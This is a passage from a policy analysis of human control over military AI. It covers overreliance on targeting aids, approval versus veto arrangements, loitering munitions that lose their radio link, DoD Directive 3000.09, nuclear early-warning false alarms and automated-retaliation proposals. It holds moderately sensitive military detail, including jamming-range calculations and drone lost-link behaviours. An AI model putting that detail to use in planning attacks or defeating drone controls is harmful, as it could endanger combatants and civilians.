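### What helps people catch mistakes

One promising remedy for overreliance on AI is to make people think before they accept its answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance when people planned healthy meals. A targeting system could require an officer to study the evidence for a set time before the recommendation appears, or show the recommendation only if the officer asks for it. The improvement may not be as large in a headquarters under attack as it was in meal planning.

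In all three identification experiments, people recorded their own answer before they saw the advice, and many still abandoned correct answers, so recording an answer first is not enough by itself. An officer using Maven often sees the machine's label first and has even less chance to form an independent judgment. The forced pause is more likely to help if the officer can use it to examine evidence that the software did not produce.

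Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs encourage people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations are less reliable, because oversimplified or demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. That is another reason for caution about letting a language model draft the legal justification for a strike.

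In Holbrook and colleagues' online experiment, making the machine less humanlike only slightly reduced how often participants reversed their identifications when it disagreed with them. They did so in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid robot and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box. Removing the face and voice might be worthwhile because it costs little, but it would not prevent most of the reversals.

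The cadets' results suggest that training may do more, but researchers would have to assign comparable people to different courses to find out which part of the cadets' education helped. Practice with failing automation would be particularly useful to test. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis gave participants such practice beforehand, so they may have performed worse than a crew that had regularly rehearsed failures.

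### Approval compared with supervision

Few experiments have compared the two arrangements directly. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) did so in a simulated flying task. Under partial automation, a computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task than they did under full automation, and they kept the aircraft on track better than when they did everything by hand. The paper recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot because of these results.

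That is direct evidence for keeping a human in the loop, but it concerns pilots' alertness more than their ability to reject a bad target. The experiments on advice suggest that alert people may still approve bad targets. Those experiments had no matching group of supervisors, so they cannot show whether a person with a veto would have caught more or fewer errors.

The stronger argument for approval concerns targets that nobody has time to review. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that people catch half of the errors they examine and reject no correct targets. Suppose also that every veto in the supervised arrangement arrives in time.

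| Outcome | Person must approve | Person can only veto |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets attacked if people review all 1,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong targets attacked if people review only 600 | 15 | 35 |
| Correct targets not attacked if people review only 600 | 380 | 0 |

The two arrangements give the same result when people can review every target. If reviewers fall behind, requiring approval prevents attacks on the 20 wrong targets among the 400 nobody has examined, but also on the 380 correct ones. Supervision would do worse than the table shows if some vetoes came too late.

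For planned strikes, this favours approval, because strikes on valid targets can usually wait, whereas killing a civilian is irreversible. But approval keeps this advantage only if the queue is allowed to grow. If a commander orders staff to clear all 1,000 by midnight, they have a reason to approve the last 400 without looking. If they do, 35 wrong targets would be attacked under either arrangement. For a ship facing a saturation attack, the 380 correct targets would be incoming missiles, and waiting for approval could kill far more people than the 20 extra mistakes.

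## Drones and loitering munitions that lose their radio link

Approval and supervision both depend on the operator's instructions reaching the weapon. A ship's crew can usually count on that, but a drone's operator relies on a radio link that the enemy is trying to break. If the link fails, a drone that needs approval can't attack any new targets, and the operator can no longer supervise a drone that is allowed to attack without approval.

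Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it and explode. They are especially vulnerable to losing their radio link because they spend their last seconds low and close to the enemy, where the link is usually weakest.

### How a drone loses its link

Most small drones use radio frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can block them. The radar-horizon formula for ships gives a rough limit for drones. If the operator's antenna is 2 metres above smooth ground, a drone 20 kilometres away loses contact when it drops below about 12 metres. It must fly that low to hit a vehicle, so it would lose the link just before impact even without jamming. A second drone flying higher can relay the signal, but the enemy can jam or shoot down the relay.

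A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the link uses. Both the noise and the operator's signal weaken with the square of distance. If the antennas are similar and the link fails once the noise is as strong as the signal, the drone loses contact when:

**jammer power ÷ (distance to jammer)² = operator power ÷ (distance to operator)²**

Suppose an operator transmits at 1 watt and a 10-watt jammer sits beside a target 10 kilometres away. The drone loses its link with 7.6 kilometres still to fly, which takes more than four minutes at 30 metres per second. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes can help. If they made the operator's signal 100 times as effective, the link would last until the drone was 2.4 kilometres from the target, or 80 seconds away. For the link to last until the final 100 metres, the signal would have to be nearly 100,000 times as effective.

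Jamming can also cut the link in only one direction. A jammer near the target drowns out commands arriving at the drone, but it is much further from the operator's receiver, so the drone's video may still get through. The operator could then watch the drone dive at the wrong vehicle but would no longer be on the loop, because they could not stop it.

Sea water absorbs ordinary drone radio signals within centimetres. An underwater vehicle can communicate by sound, but sound carries little data and takes about 13 seconds to travel 10 kilometres and back. To use radio, the vehicle has to surface or raise an antenna, which may give away its position.

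Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable. The operator keeps a clear picture and full control down to the ground, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

### Return, hold, continue or search

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when the link fails. They have four main choices.

| Response | What the drone may attack | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
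| Return to base | Nothing | No approval can arrive, so there is no attack |
| Hold and wait for the link | Nothing until the link recovers | The human is back in the loop if contact resumes |
| Continue to a target already chosen | Only that target | The approval stands, but nobody can withdraw it |
| Search and choose alone | Anything that meets its criteria | The human is out of the loop |

Returning suits a reusable drone that can navigate home. A loitering munition may be unable to land, so it would instead crash or destroy itself somewhere harmless. Holding works if the drone has only passed behind a hill, but a jammer can stay on until the drone's battery runs out.

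The choice also affects what an enemy gains by jamming. An enemy can stop every attack by jamming drones that return or hold when they lose their link. Jamming doesn't protect the enemy's vehicles from drones that then search for targets alone, but it does prevent the drones' operators from calling off a mistaken attack.

A drone that loses its link but continues to a target the operator has already chosen avoids much of the effect of jamming, and the operator still decides what to attack. However, the operator cannot cancel the attack after the link fails, and how long the drone flies without that control depends on how far it was from the target when the link failed.

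### What Directive 3000.09 requires when the link fails

The first edition of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed or degraded. A jammed drone could attack only targets or specific target groups that an authorised operator had already selected. Senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside this rule, so it did not absolutely ban drones that search for targets alone.

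The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no equivalent sentence, but its definitions lead to nearly the same result. A drone designed to pick its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review. Scharre (2023) led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, but his commentary on the new one, *NOTEWORTHY*, does not list the deletion among the most significant changes.

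The deletion still matters because the current wording depends on what people intend. Under the 2023 edition, a drone with no planned autonomous mode that selects a new target after losing its link has failed, and designers must reduce such failures to an acceptable level. The old rule described a specific test, which was to cut the link and see whether the drone picked a target that nobody had selected. Testers can still do this, and weapons are expected to work against realistic countermeasures under the current edition, but it no longer specifically mentions this behaviour.

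The directive's limits on time and area also apply to autonomous drones. A drone without a link cannot get more input from its operator, so it has to stop once it reaches those limits. The directive does not require a drone still within the limits to stop merely because it has lost contact.

The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Read literally, this means a drone that keeps choosing targets after jamming has cut off its operator is not supervised. It would need senior review even if it only defended other drones, a task that is normally exempt. To remain in the supervised category, it would have to cease fire when the link failed or give the operator another way to stop it. The words about failure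 would lose much of their meaning if a normally reliable link were enough, as a service might argue.

This reading has mattered more since 2023, because a supervised weapon no longer needs people nearby to be exempt from special approval. Scharre points out that the 2012 exemption covered only weapons located with people, who could shut them down by hand. The Pentagon can now put a supervised defensive weapon on an uncrewed vessel without that approval, and if the link fails, nobody is aboard to shut the weapon down.

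Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

### Three stages of an attack

**Final guidance onto a chosen vehicle.** In terminal guidance, an operator marks a vehicle on the screen and the drone's software follows its image. If the link fails, the drone keeps steering towards the vehicle and hits it. This is semi-autonomous under both editions, because a person chose the target and the software only homes in on it. The operator was in the loop when choosing the target but cannot call off the strike after the link fails. A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes about 33 seconds to cover 1 kilometre, and in that time a bus could stop beside the target.

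Terminal guidance can bring a large military benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 per cent of drones lose their link on the final approach, and that piloted drones hit 60 per cent of the time if the link holds and 5 per cent if it fails. Overall, 21.5 per cent would hit. If terminal guidance raised the hit rate after a lost link to 50 per cent, the overall rate would be 53 per cent. The same guidance would add almost nothing where there is little jamming, so a hit rate from one battlefield may not apply to another. A hit rate also does not measure human control unless it separates hits on the chosen vehicle from hits on decoys, wrecks and other vehicles.

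**Reacquiring the vehicle after it moves.** If the vehicle drives behind some trees and the drone loses sight of it, the directive would let the drone find it again, since an operator selected it. The difficulty is making sure that it is the same vehicle. At 36 kilometres an hour, a vehicle can be up to 50 metres away after 5 seconds and 600 metres away after a minute. If there are five similar vehicles per square kilometre, there will probably be no others within 50 metres, but there will be between five and six on average within 600 metres.

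After 5 seconds, the drone is very likely to be following the operator's choice. After a minute, it is choosing among several candidates unless it can recognise something distinctive, such as damage or a marking. Designers can make the drone give up after a set time or if the match is too weak, but the directive does not set either threshold. If the drone killed the people in the wrong vehicle, its classification would depend on what the designers intended. It would be an autonomous weapon in substance if they meant it to attack the nearest lookalike, but a semi-autonomous weapon that had failed if they meant it to attack only the original vehicle.

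**Searching an area for a type of vehicle.** The operator specifies a model of tank and an area, and the drone attacks any match it finds. A type of target is not a specific target group, so the drone is autonomous and needs senior review. The old rule would have stopped a semi-autonomous drone from switching to this kind of search when it lost its link. Scharre calls the new definition of a specific target group the most significant clarification in the 2023 edition, because it settles how much a semi-autonomous weapon may select on its own. The definition is clear in this case but less helpful for reacquisition, where the drone may go from seeking the selected vehicle to seeking any vehicle of that type without anyone changing its instructions.

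### Drones already in use

Tan describes several weapons that fall at different points along this range.

| Weapon | Reported capability | Person's reported role | Category under the 2023 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions (US) | Pursues a selected target after losing its link | Pilots it until the final dive | Semi-autonomous |
| Altius 600 and 700 (US) | Recognise and track targets, and coordinate with one another | Decides whether to engage | Semi-autonomous as used |
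| Quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb (Ukraine, June 2025) | Adjust course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets | Selects the final target groups | Probably semi-autonomous |
| V2U (Russia, February 2025) | Finds, selects and attacks targets without a link | None after launch | Autonomous, if the reports are right |
| Kargu-2 (Turkish-made, reported in Libya in 2021) | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on who selected the targets |

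The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, is the simplest case. Its operator gave up control only for the final dive, although the guidance could have taken over earlier if the link failed. Waiting until the dive has little downside if the link lasts. Under heavy jamming, operators would have a reason to hand over control sooner, which would lengthen the time in which they could not cancel the attack.

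Anduril's Altius could do more than its operators reportedly allow. It runs on the company's Lattice software, which can coordinate teams of drones that hunt targets together under one person's command. Anduril's marketing described the operator as on the loop, but its chief executive described the operator as in the loop. If the radio link drops after an Altius has found a target but before the operator has responded, the drone should not attack under the chief executive's description, but could under the marketing description.

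Tan attributes the Altius's restraint to both its design and standard operating procedure, but the procedure is a weaker safeguard when the link fails. It governs only what the operator does, and an operator who is cut off cannot control the drone, which follows the software it carries. A software lock that prevents attacks without consent would still work under jamming.

Operation Spiderweb was a Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia. A radio link was hard to guarantee at that distance, so it was useful for the drones to be able to continue without one. Parked aircraft are also nearly ideal targets for this method because they don't move, look distinctive from above and are unlikely to have similar-looking civilian aircraft beside them on a military airfield. If a drone ranked only aircraft within the group its operator had selected, it stayed within the semi-autonomous definition.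 Success on an airfield does not show that the same software could safely pick out vehicles on a road.

Russia's V2U is the clearest example of a drone that reportedly searches for and chooses targets on its own. Tan writes that it can do everything from finding a target to striking it in places where radio control is impossible. The description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which can examine captured drones, but Ukraine is also a party to the war. A drone that can select targets may not have done so on a particular mission, so each strike would need its own evidence.

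The Kargu-2 dispute shows how hard that evidence is to get. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described the Libyan government's use of this small Turkish drone against supply convoys and retreating fighters. The drones reportedly identified and attacked them with no data connection to an operator, which led some analysts to call the weapon fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that description and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

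A drone that attacks without a data connection may have selected its own target, or it may have used terminal guidance to hit a target that an operator selected before losing contact. To determine which happened, investigators would need the drone's settings, its flight record or testimony from its operators. Wreckage could show what the Kargu-2 was able to do, but probably not whether an operator had selected the convoy.

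### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon wants to operate far more drones than it has in the past. In 2023, Kathleen Hicks, who had approved the current directive that January, launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years. Hicks said these drones were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop. Under the directive, she is right, because a drone can fly itself and still wait for a person to select its target. But the more drones there are, the harder it is to have each one wait for a person. At five drones per operator, 2,000 drones in the air would need 400 operators and 2,000 working links.

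The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is meant to go further, with a four-star officer in charge. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* links the decision to the war in Ukraine, where drones have caused an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties. Creating a full combatant command requires legislation, but according to Vincent, the November memo says the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

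Little is public about how people will control the new command's weapons. Its approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States. The mission statement does not mention operators, approval or lost links. To save money, designers could leave out jam-resistant radios, which are expensive, or include them so that operators can avoid wasting drones on decoys.

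Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the project to set up the command, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Commanders in each region could choose their own mix, because the Pacific and Europe pose different problems.

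This plan fits semi-autonomous drones well because they need no senior review. It is harder to reconcile with drones that search for targets on their own, because senior officials would have to approve such a drone before its first combat trial unless the deputy secretary waived the review. A substantial change in the targets or environment requires another review, so approval for use against warships in the Pacific might not cover tanks in Europe. A substantial change to the algorithms also requires another review, but West and Strasiser want "a system built to adapt at scale".

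A drone could also enter service with a person selecting its targets and later gain a search mode through a software update. The directive requires such a change to be reviewed. Human Rights Watch thought this part of the 2023 edition might address an old complaint that early armed drones had escaped proper review because they entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft. The safeguard depends on somebody recognising an update as a new weapon, which will be harder if engineers update thousands of drones every few weeks.

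Tan knows of no reports so far that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but says that Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually lead to one. In June a Pentagon official denied that the department's AI selects or strikes targets autonomously, NDTV reported. The official also said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and made no exception for jamming. If attacking a new target counts as critical, a drone that loses its link would have to return, hold or continue to a target that someone had already chosen.

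### Can limits set before launch replace a live link?

Supporters of autonomous drones can argue that people do not need a live link to exercise judgment. Before launch, a commander can limit a drone to a certain area, period and type of target, after checking that everything matching those limits is a lawful target. The drone then carries out the commander's decision. The directive partly follows this approach. Scharre concludes from its rule on time and area that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography".

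Tight limits on the search area can greatly reduce mistakes. Suppose there are ten civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the drone's software mistakes one in 200 of them for a tank. In an area of 100 square kilometres, it could make about five false identifications. If there were only one real tank, five of its six possible targets would be wrong. In an area of 4 square kilometres, it would make an average of 0.2 false identifications, so if the tank was there, about one in six possible targets would be wrong. The risk would be lower still over a stretch of open sea with no civilian ships. But the directive sets no maximum area or time, so a weapon can operate within set limits and still search a very large area.

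The main objection is that conditions change after launch. The tank crew may surrender, an ambulance may pull up, friendly troops may capture the vehicle, or a ceasefire may begin. An operator with a link could cancel the attack for any of these reasons, but a drone without a link would need software to recognise each one. The risk grows with time. If there is a 1 per cent chance each minute of a change that ought to stop the attack, the chance of at least one such change is about 0.5 per cent during a half-minute dive and 26 per cent during a half-hour search.

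Armies already use weapons they cannot recall, including artillery shells. A drone in terminal guidance is comparable, since it and a shell both strike within a minute or so of a person's decision. The comparison is weaker for a long search, because a gunner chooses where a shell will land, while a searching drone selects its target long after the commander last looked at the area. The commander knows what type of target the drone will attack but may not know which one, where in the area it will be or what will be next to it.

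Jamming that cuts a drone's radio link may also weaken the limits set on its mission. A time limit is the most dependable because a clock works without any signal. An area limit requires the drone to know where it is, and jammers often block satellite navigation too. If a drone's estimate of its position drifted by 2 per cent of the distance flown, it would be wrong by 400 metres after 20 kilometres, and the software could then place a village inside the permitted area by mistake. Decoys and camouflage can defeat a limit on the type of target. The commander would therefore need to leave a margin around the area and assume that the drone will misidentify some targets.

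The directive's definition of an unintended engagement only partly covers harm to bystanders. Human Rights Watch objected that the 2023 edition refers to force "against" unintended targets, where the previous one referred to force that resulted in damage to them. A Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The current text still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so the change is less drastic than Human Rights Watch suggested. But if a jammed drone hit the right tank after a bus had stopped beside it, the engagement might count as unintended only if the harm to the passengers exceeded what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allowed.

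Human Rights Watch welcomed the added geographic limit but wants a ban on weapons that target people, and on any that select targets without meaningful human control. The case for a ban is strongest for attacks on people, since a person can surrender or be wounded without looking much different to a small camera. Restricting the weapon to a narrow area and a few minutes' search may preserve most of what a live operator would have contributed against warships or air-defence radars, but would not do so against trucks on a road that civilians also use.

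A designer could also make permission to attack expire soon after the last contact with the operator. A drone might then have two minutes to finish an attack on a selected vehicle and no authority to start another attack. The enemy could still defeat the drone by jamming it early enough, and a commander who chose this design would have to accept those losses.

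## Nuclear launch: where the United States keeps the decision human

The United States keeps a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, even though a president who hesitated over a warning of nuclear attack could lose hundreds of missiles in their silos. That is a far greater loss than the drone, and perhaps the target, that a commander loses when a jammed drone gives up its attack. Formal US nuclear policy uses the phrase "human in the loop", which Directive 3000.09 never does.

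### What the United States has promised

AI could help inform the president about an attack, recommend a response, initiate a launch and execute the order. The American commitments cover different parts of this list.

The broadest commitment is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), under which the United States will "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to ..." the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, the United States, Britain and France had promised "human control and involvement" for the same kinds of action.

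President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An American official told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project. The statement does not cover the warning that would prompt such a decision.

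Congress added its own wording in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), under which AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the validation of communications from command authorities and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This principle keeps a human in the loop because somebody has to act to carry out the President's decision.

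The second Trump administration at first left the 2022 promise in doubt. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal nuclear posture review because the 2018 version was good enough, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). But in May the administration renewed the promise in a report for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The report pledges to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

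The 2026 version omits the phrase "all actions critical to", possibly just to shorten the text. But on a strict reading, the 2022 wording requires a person at every critical step in preparing a warning, while one duty officer somewhere in the process might satisfy the 2026 wording.

| Commitment | Informing | Recommending | Initiating | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Only if it counts as informing | Yes, the president decides | Yes |
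| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | No | No | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
| Report to the treaty conference, 2026 | Yes | Only if it counts as informing | Yes, the president decides | Yes |

None of these is a legal prohibition. A president can replace a posture review, and the Biden–Xi sentence is a political statement rather than a treaty. Section 1638 is law, but it declares what policy "should" protect and attaches no penalty. By contrast, a clause in the Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would bar AI from the decision to launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (November 2026) found it unclear whether the United States or China had taken any steps in line with the 2024 statement.

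Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). "SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's name for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which would presumably include a nuclear launch. But the agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Being "involved" could also mean approving a decision, supervising it or receiving a report about it.

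On the same day, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### From a sensor to the president

A warning of missile attack passes through roughly five stages:

1. **Detection.** Infrared satellites spot the heat of a rocket's exhaust, usually within a minute or so of launch. Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later, when it rises above their horizon.
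2. **Assessment.** Officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, compare the two and judge whether the attack is real.
3. **Conference.** Duty officers at NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre confer by telephone and bring in more senior people if the evidence gets stronger.
4. **Decision.** The president hears the options and chooses one, or none.
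5. **Execution.** The president confirms his identity with a code, the command centre sends the order, and crews carry it out.

No order goes out unless the president acts at stage 4, and the crews must then act at stage 5, so human inaction at either stage prevents a launch.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 minutes or less. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide. The actual time depends heavily on how long the steps before the decision take. During a false alarm in November 1979, NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

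Suppose detection takes one minute, assessment takes those eight, and sending and carrying out an order takes five. If a missile will arrive in 30 minutes, the president and advisers have 16 minutes to decide. If it will arrive in 10, only one minute remains after the assessment, less than the five needed to send and carry out the order.

These deadlines apply only if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. A president willing to wait can retaliate hours or days later from submarines at sea.

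### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. A false warning had entered the computer at NORAD's operations centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, according to a memorandum for President Carter in the National Security Archive's collection. As designed, the computer automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The apparent cause was routine testing.

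Officers discovered the mistake when they checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected no missiles. By the National Security Archive's dating, it was during this alarm that a telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with news of a Soviet attack. He was about to call the president when NORAD's warning proved false.

A failing computer chip caused the next famous alarm, in the early hours of 3 June 1980. The number of missiles on the screens kept changing in ways that made no military sense, and again the sensors had detected nothing. Some of the missiles appeared to come from submarines, so anyone who believed the screens would have thought there were only minutes left.

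The computers produced almost identical information on the afternoon of 6 June. This time officers dealt with it without calling a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Some bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The officers' restraint was sensible after what had happened three days earlier, but repeated false alarms could make people too slow to believe a real warning.

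A real launch can cause a false alarm too. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired two missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers could not dismiss the warning by checking the sensors, because the missiles were real. They had to track both until it was clear that they would land in the Soviet Far East, and they ended their conference after five minutes, according to a White House record at the National Security Archive. By then the aircraft meant to carry the president in a nuclear war had started moving.

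Another false warning from the Carter years, of a missile from a submarine off Oregon, might have left less than five minutes to respond. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes the Pentagon's call to William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant. Odom said the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

After three incidents in May and June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation very serious. He thought there might be another false alert but that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The alarms partly support his view. People stopped every one before the president had to decide anything, but in November and June they could do so because they had a source of information independent of the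 faulty computer.

### Why approval survives such short deadlines

The Navy lets a ship's guns fire without approval because a crew that waits may die. A president deciding on a nuclear launch may also be under time pressure, but the choice is different, partly because a mistaken launch would do far more harm. Nobody can recall a launched ballistic missile, and the country it hit would probably retaliate.

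Even a small error rate would be intolerable if every serious warning could lead to a launch. Suppose there were six alarms a year, roughly the pace of 1979 and 1980, and an automatic system mistook 1 per cent of them for real attacks. The chance of at least one mistaken launch within ten years would be about 45 per cent. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it would still be about 6 per cent.

Waiting is also less dangerous than it is aboard a ship. The 2022 review describes American nuclear forces as "postured to withstand an initial attack". According to the review, the United States can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so, and would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. An enemy who destroyed every missile silo would still face the submarines, so a president who doubts a warning can wait for proof and still be able to respond.

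This argument is weaker for the silo-based missiles, which a president might have to use quickly or lose. The review opposed taking them further off alert because an enemy might then have more reason to strike first in a crisis. As long as the missiles are ready to launch on warning, advisers can urge a president to launch them.

It is also clear whose approval counts, unlike in the Minab school strike, because only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. This makes responsibility clear and means an enemy can't cause a launch by panicking or deceiving a junior officer. However, nobody else has to agree with the order, so having a human in the loop protects against a machine acting alone but not against one person's bad judgment.

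### When AI prepares the warning

A president cannot inspect a satellite's data in six minutes. If AI software decided which signals mattered, combined them and reported a 97 per cent probability of attack, the president would know only what the software had passed on, and their approval might be a formality.

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that "human in the loop" historically meant having people "verify and analyze" warning information and deal with technical problems, as well as make launch decisions. The 2022 review arguably preserves the first two roles by covering actions critical to "informing" the president. The Biden–Xi statement does not preserve them, and in section 1638 Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen the security of early-warning networks.

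It is unclear how the Pentagon applies its promise to warning systems. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying there was "no standing guidance, as far as we can tell" on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and control. Guidance could at least require that officers keep direct access to each sensor, since that access exposed the mistake in 1979.

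AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to hand over a nuclear decision or blindly follow advice that contradicts it. That is plausible when the software recommends a policy, but less reassuring when it reports a fact, because a president has no independent judgment about how many missiles are in the air.

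A better reply is that the present arrangement doesn't involve much careful thought either. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a decision-support tool could help a president compare the military effects and civilian deaths of different options when there are only minutes to decide. This could be a real improvement, since the president might otherwise have to choose from a few options that planners had written for another situation. But the tool would compare responses to an attack, so its calculations would be useless if there were no attack.

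Such tools may become more tempting as the number of nuclear options grows. Colby said in August 2026 that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options", including limited ones for regional crises, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). A limited strike in a regional war might allow hours for deliberation, giving staff time to question an AI system's recommendation. The recommending step would also become more important, and it is the step that the official commitments cover least clearly.

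### The argument for automated retaliation

Some strategists have proposed that a machine should order retaliation. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide and send an order. They warned that an enemy might be tempted to attack if it thought it could kill the president before an order went out. They proposed an AI-based system that would carry out responses chosen in advance, so that an enemy could not escape retaliation by striking quickly.

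The name comes from a Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders could activate it in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, the decision would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the surviving missiles. By this account, Perimeter kept humans in the loop, but they were junior officers with very little information.

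A system that waited for nuclear explosions would be much safer than one that acted on warning screens. None of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would have set it off, since nothing exploded. It would also address the one case where the usual rule works badly. If the president is dead, the lack of an order does not mean the president decided against retaliation.

A machine cannot easily tell a dead president from one who has chosen to wait. A single explosion, whether from an accident or a terrorist bomb, might coincide with a communications failure. Leaders would be on the loop as long as they could cancel the launch. Once they lost contact, nobody would be in or on the loop, just when the system's information was worst.

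The United States can also make retaliation likely without giving a machine the decision. It can keep submarines hidden, protect communications and move a lawful successor to safety if the president dies. These measures address the fear of a sudden attack on the leadership while leaving a person able to decide that a warning is false or that a limited attack does not justify a larger response. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues that launch decisions should stay with human leaders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) describes a growing international consensus on that point.

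Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* warns that an arms race could erode that consensus and gradually push AI up the chain of command. The pressure to automate may also differ between countries. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with the arms-control specialists Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Russia relies more heavily on land-based missiles, so it has more to lose from a surprise attack. If American weapons could reach Moscow in a few minutes, Russian leaders would have more reason to rely on automation, and a false alarm in Russia could then create an emergency for the United States.

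## Attempts in 2026 to make human control a binding requirement

A president can withdraw the promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress. In 2026, three groups tried to create obligations that the Pentagon could not drop by itself: an AI company through a contract, a Senate committee through a statute, and many countries through a treaty.

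### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put one of the most advanced AI models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" without either restriction.

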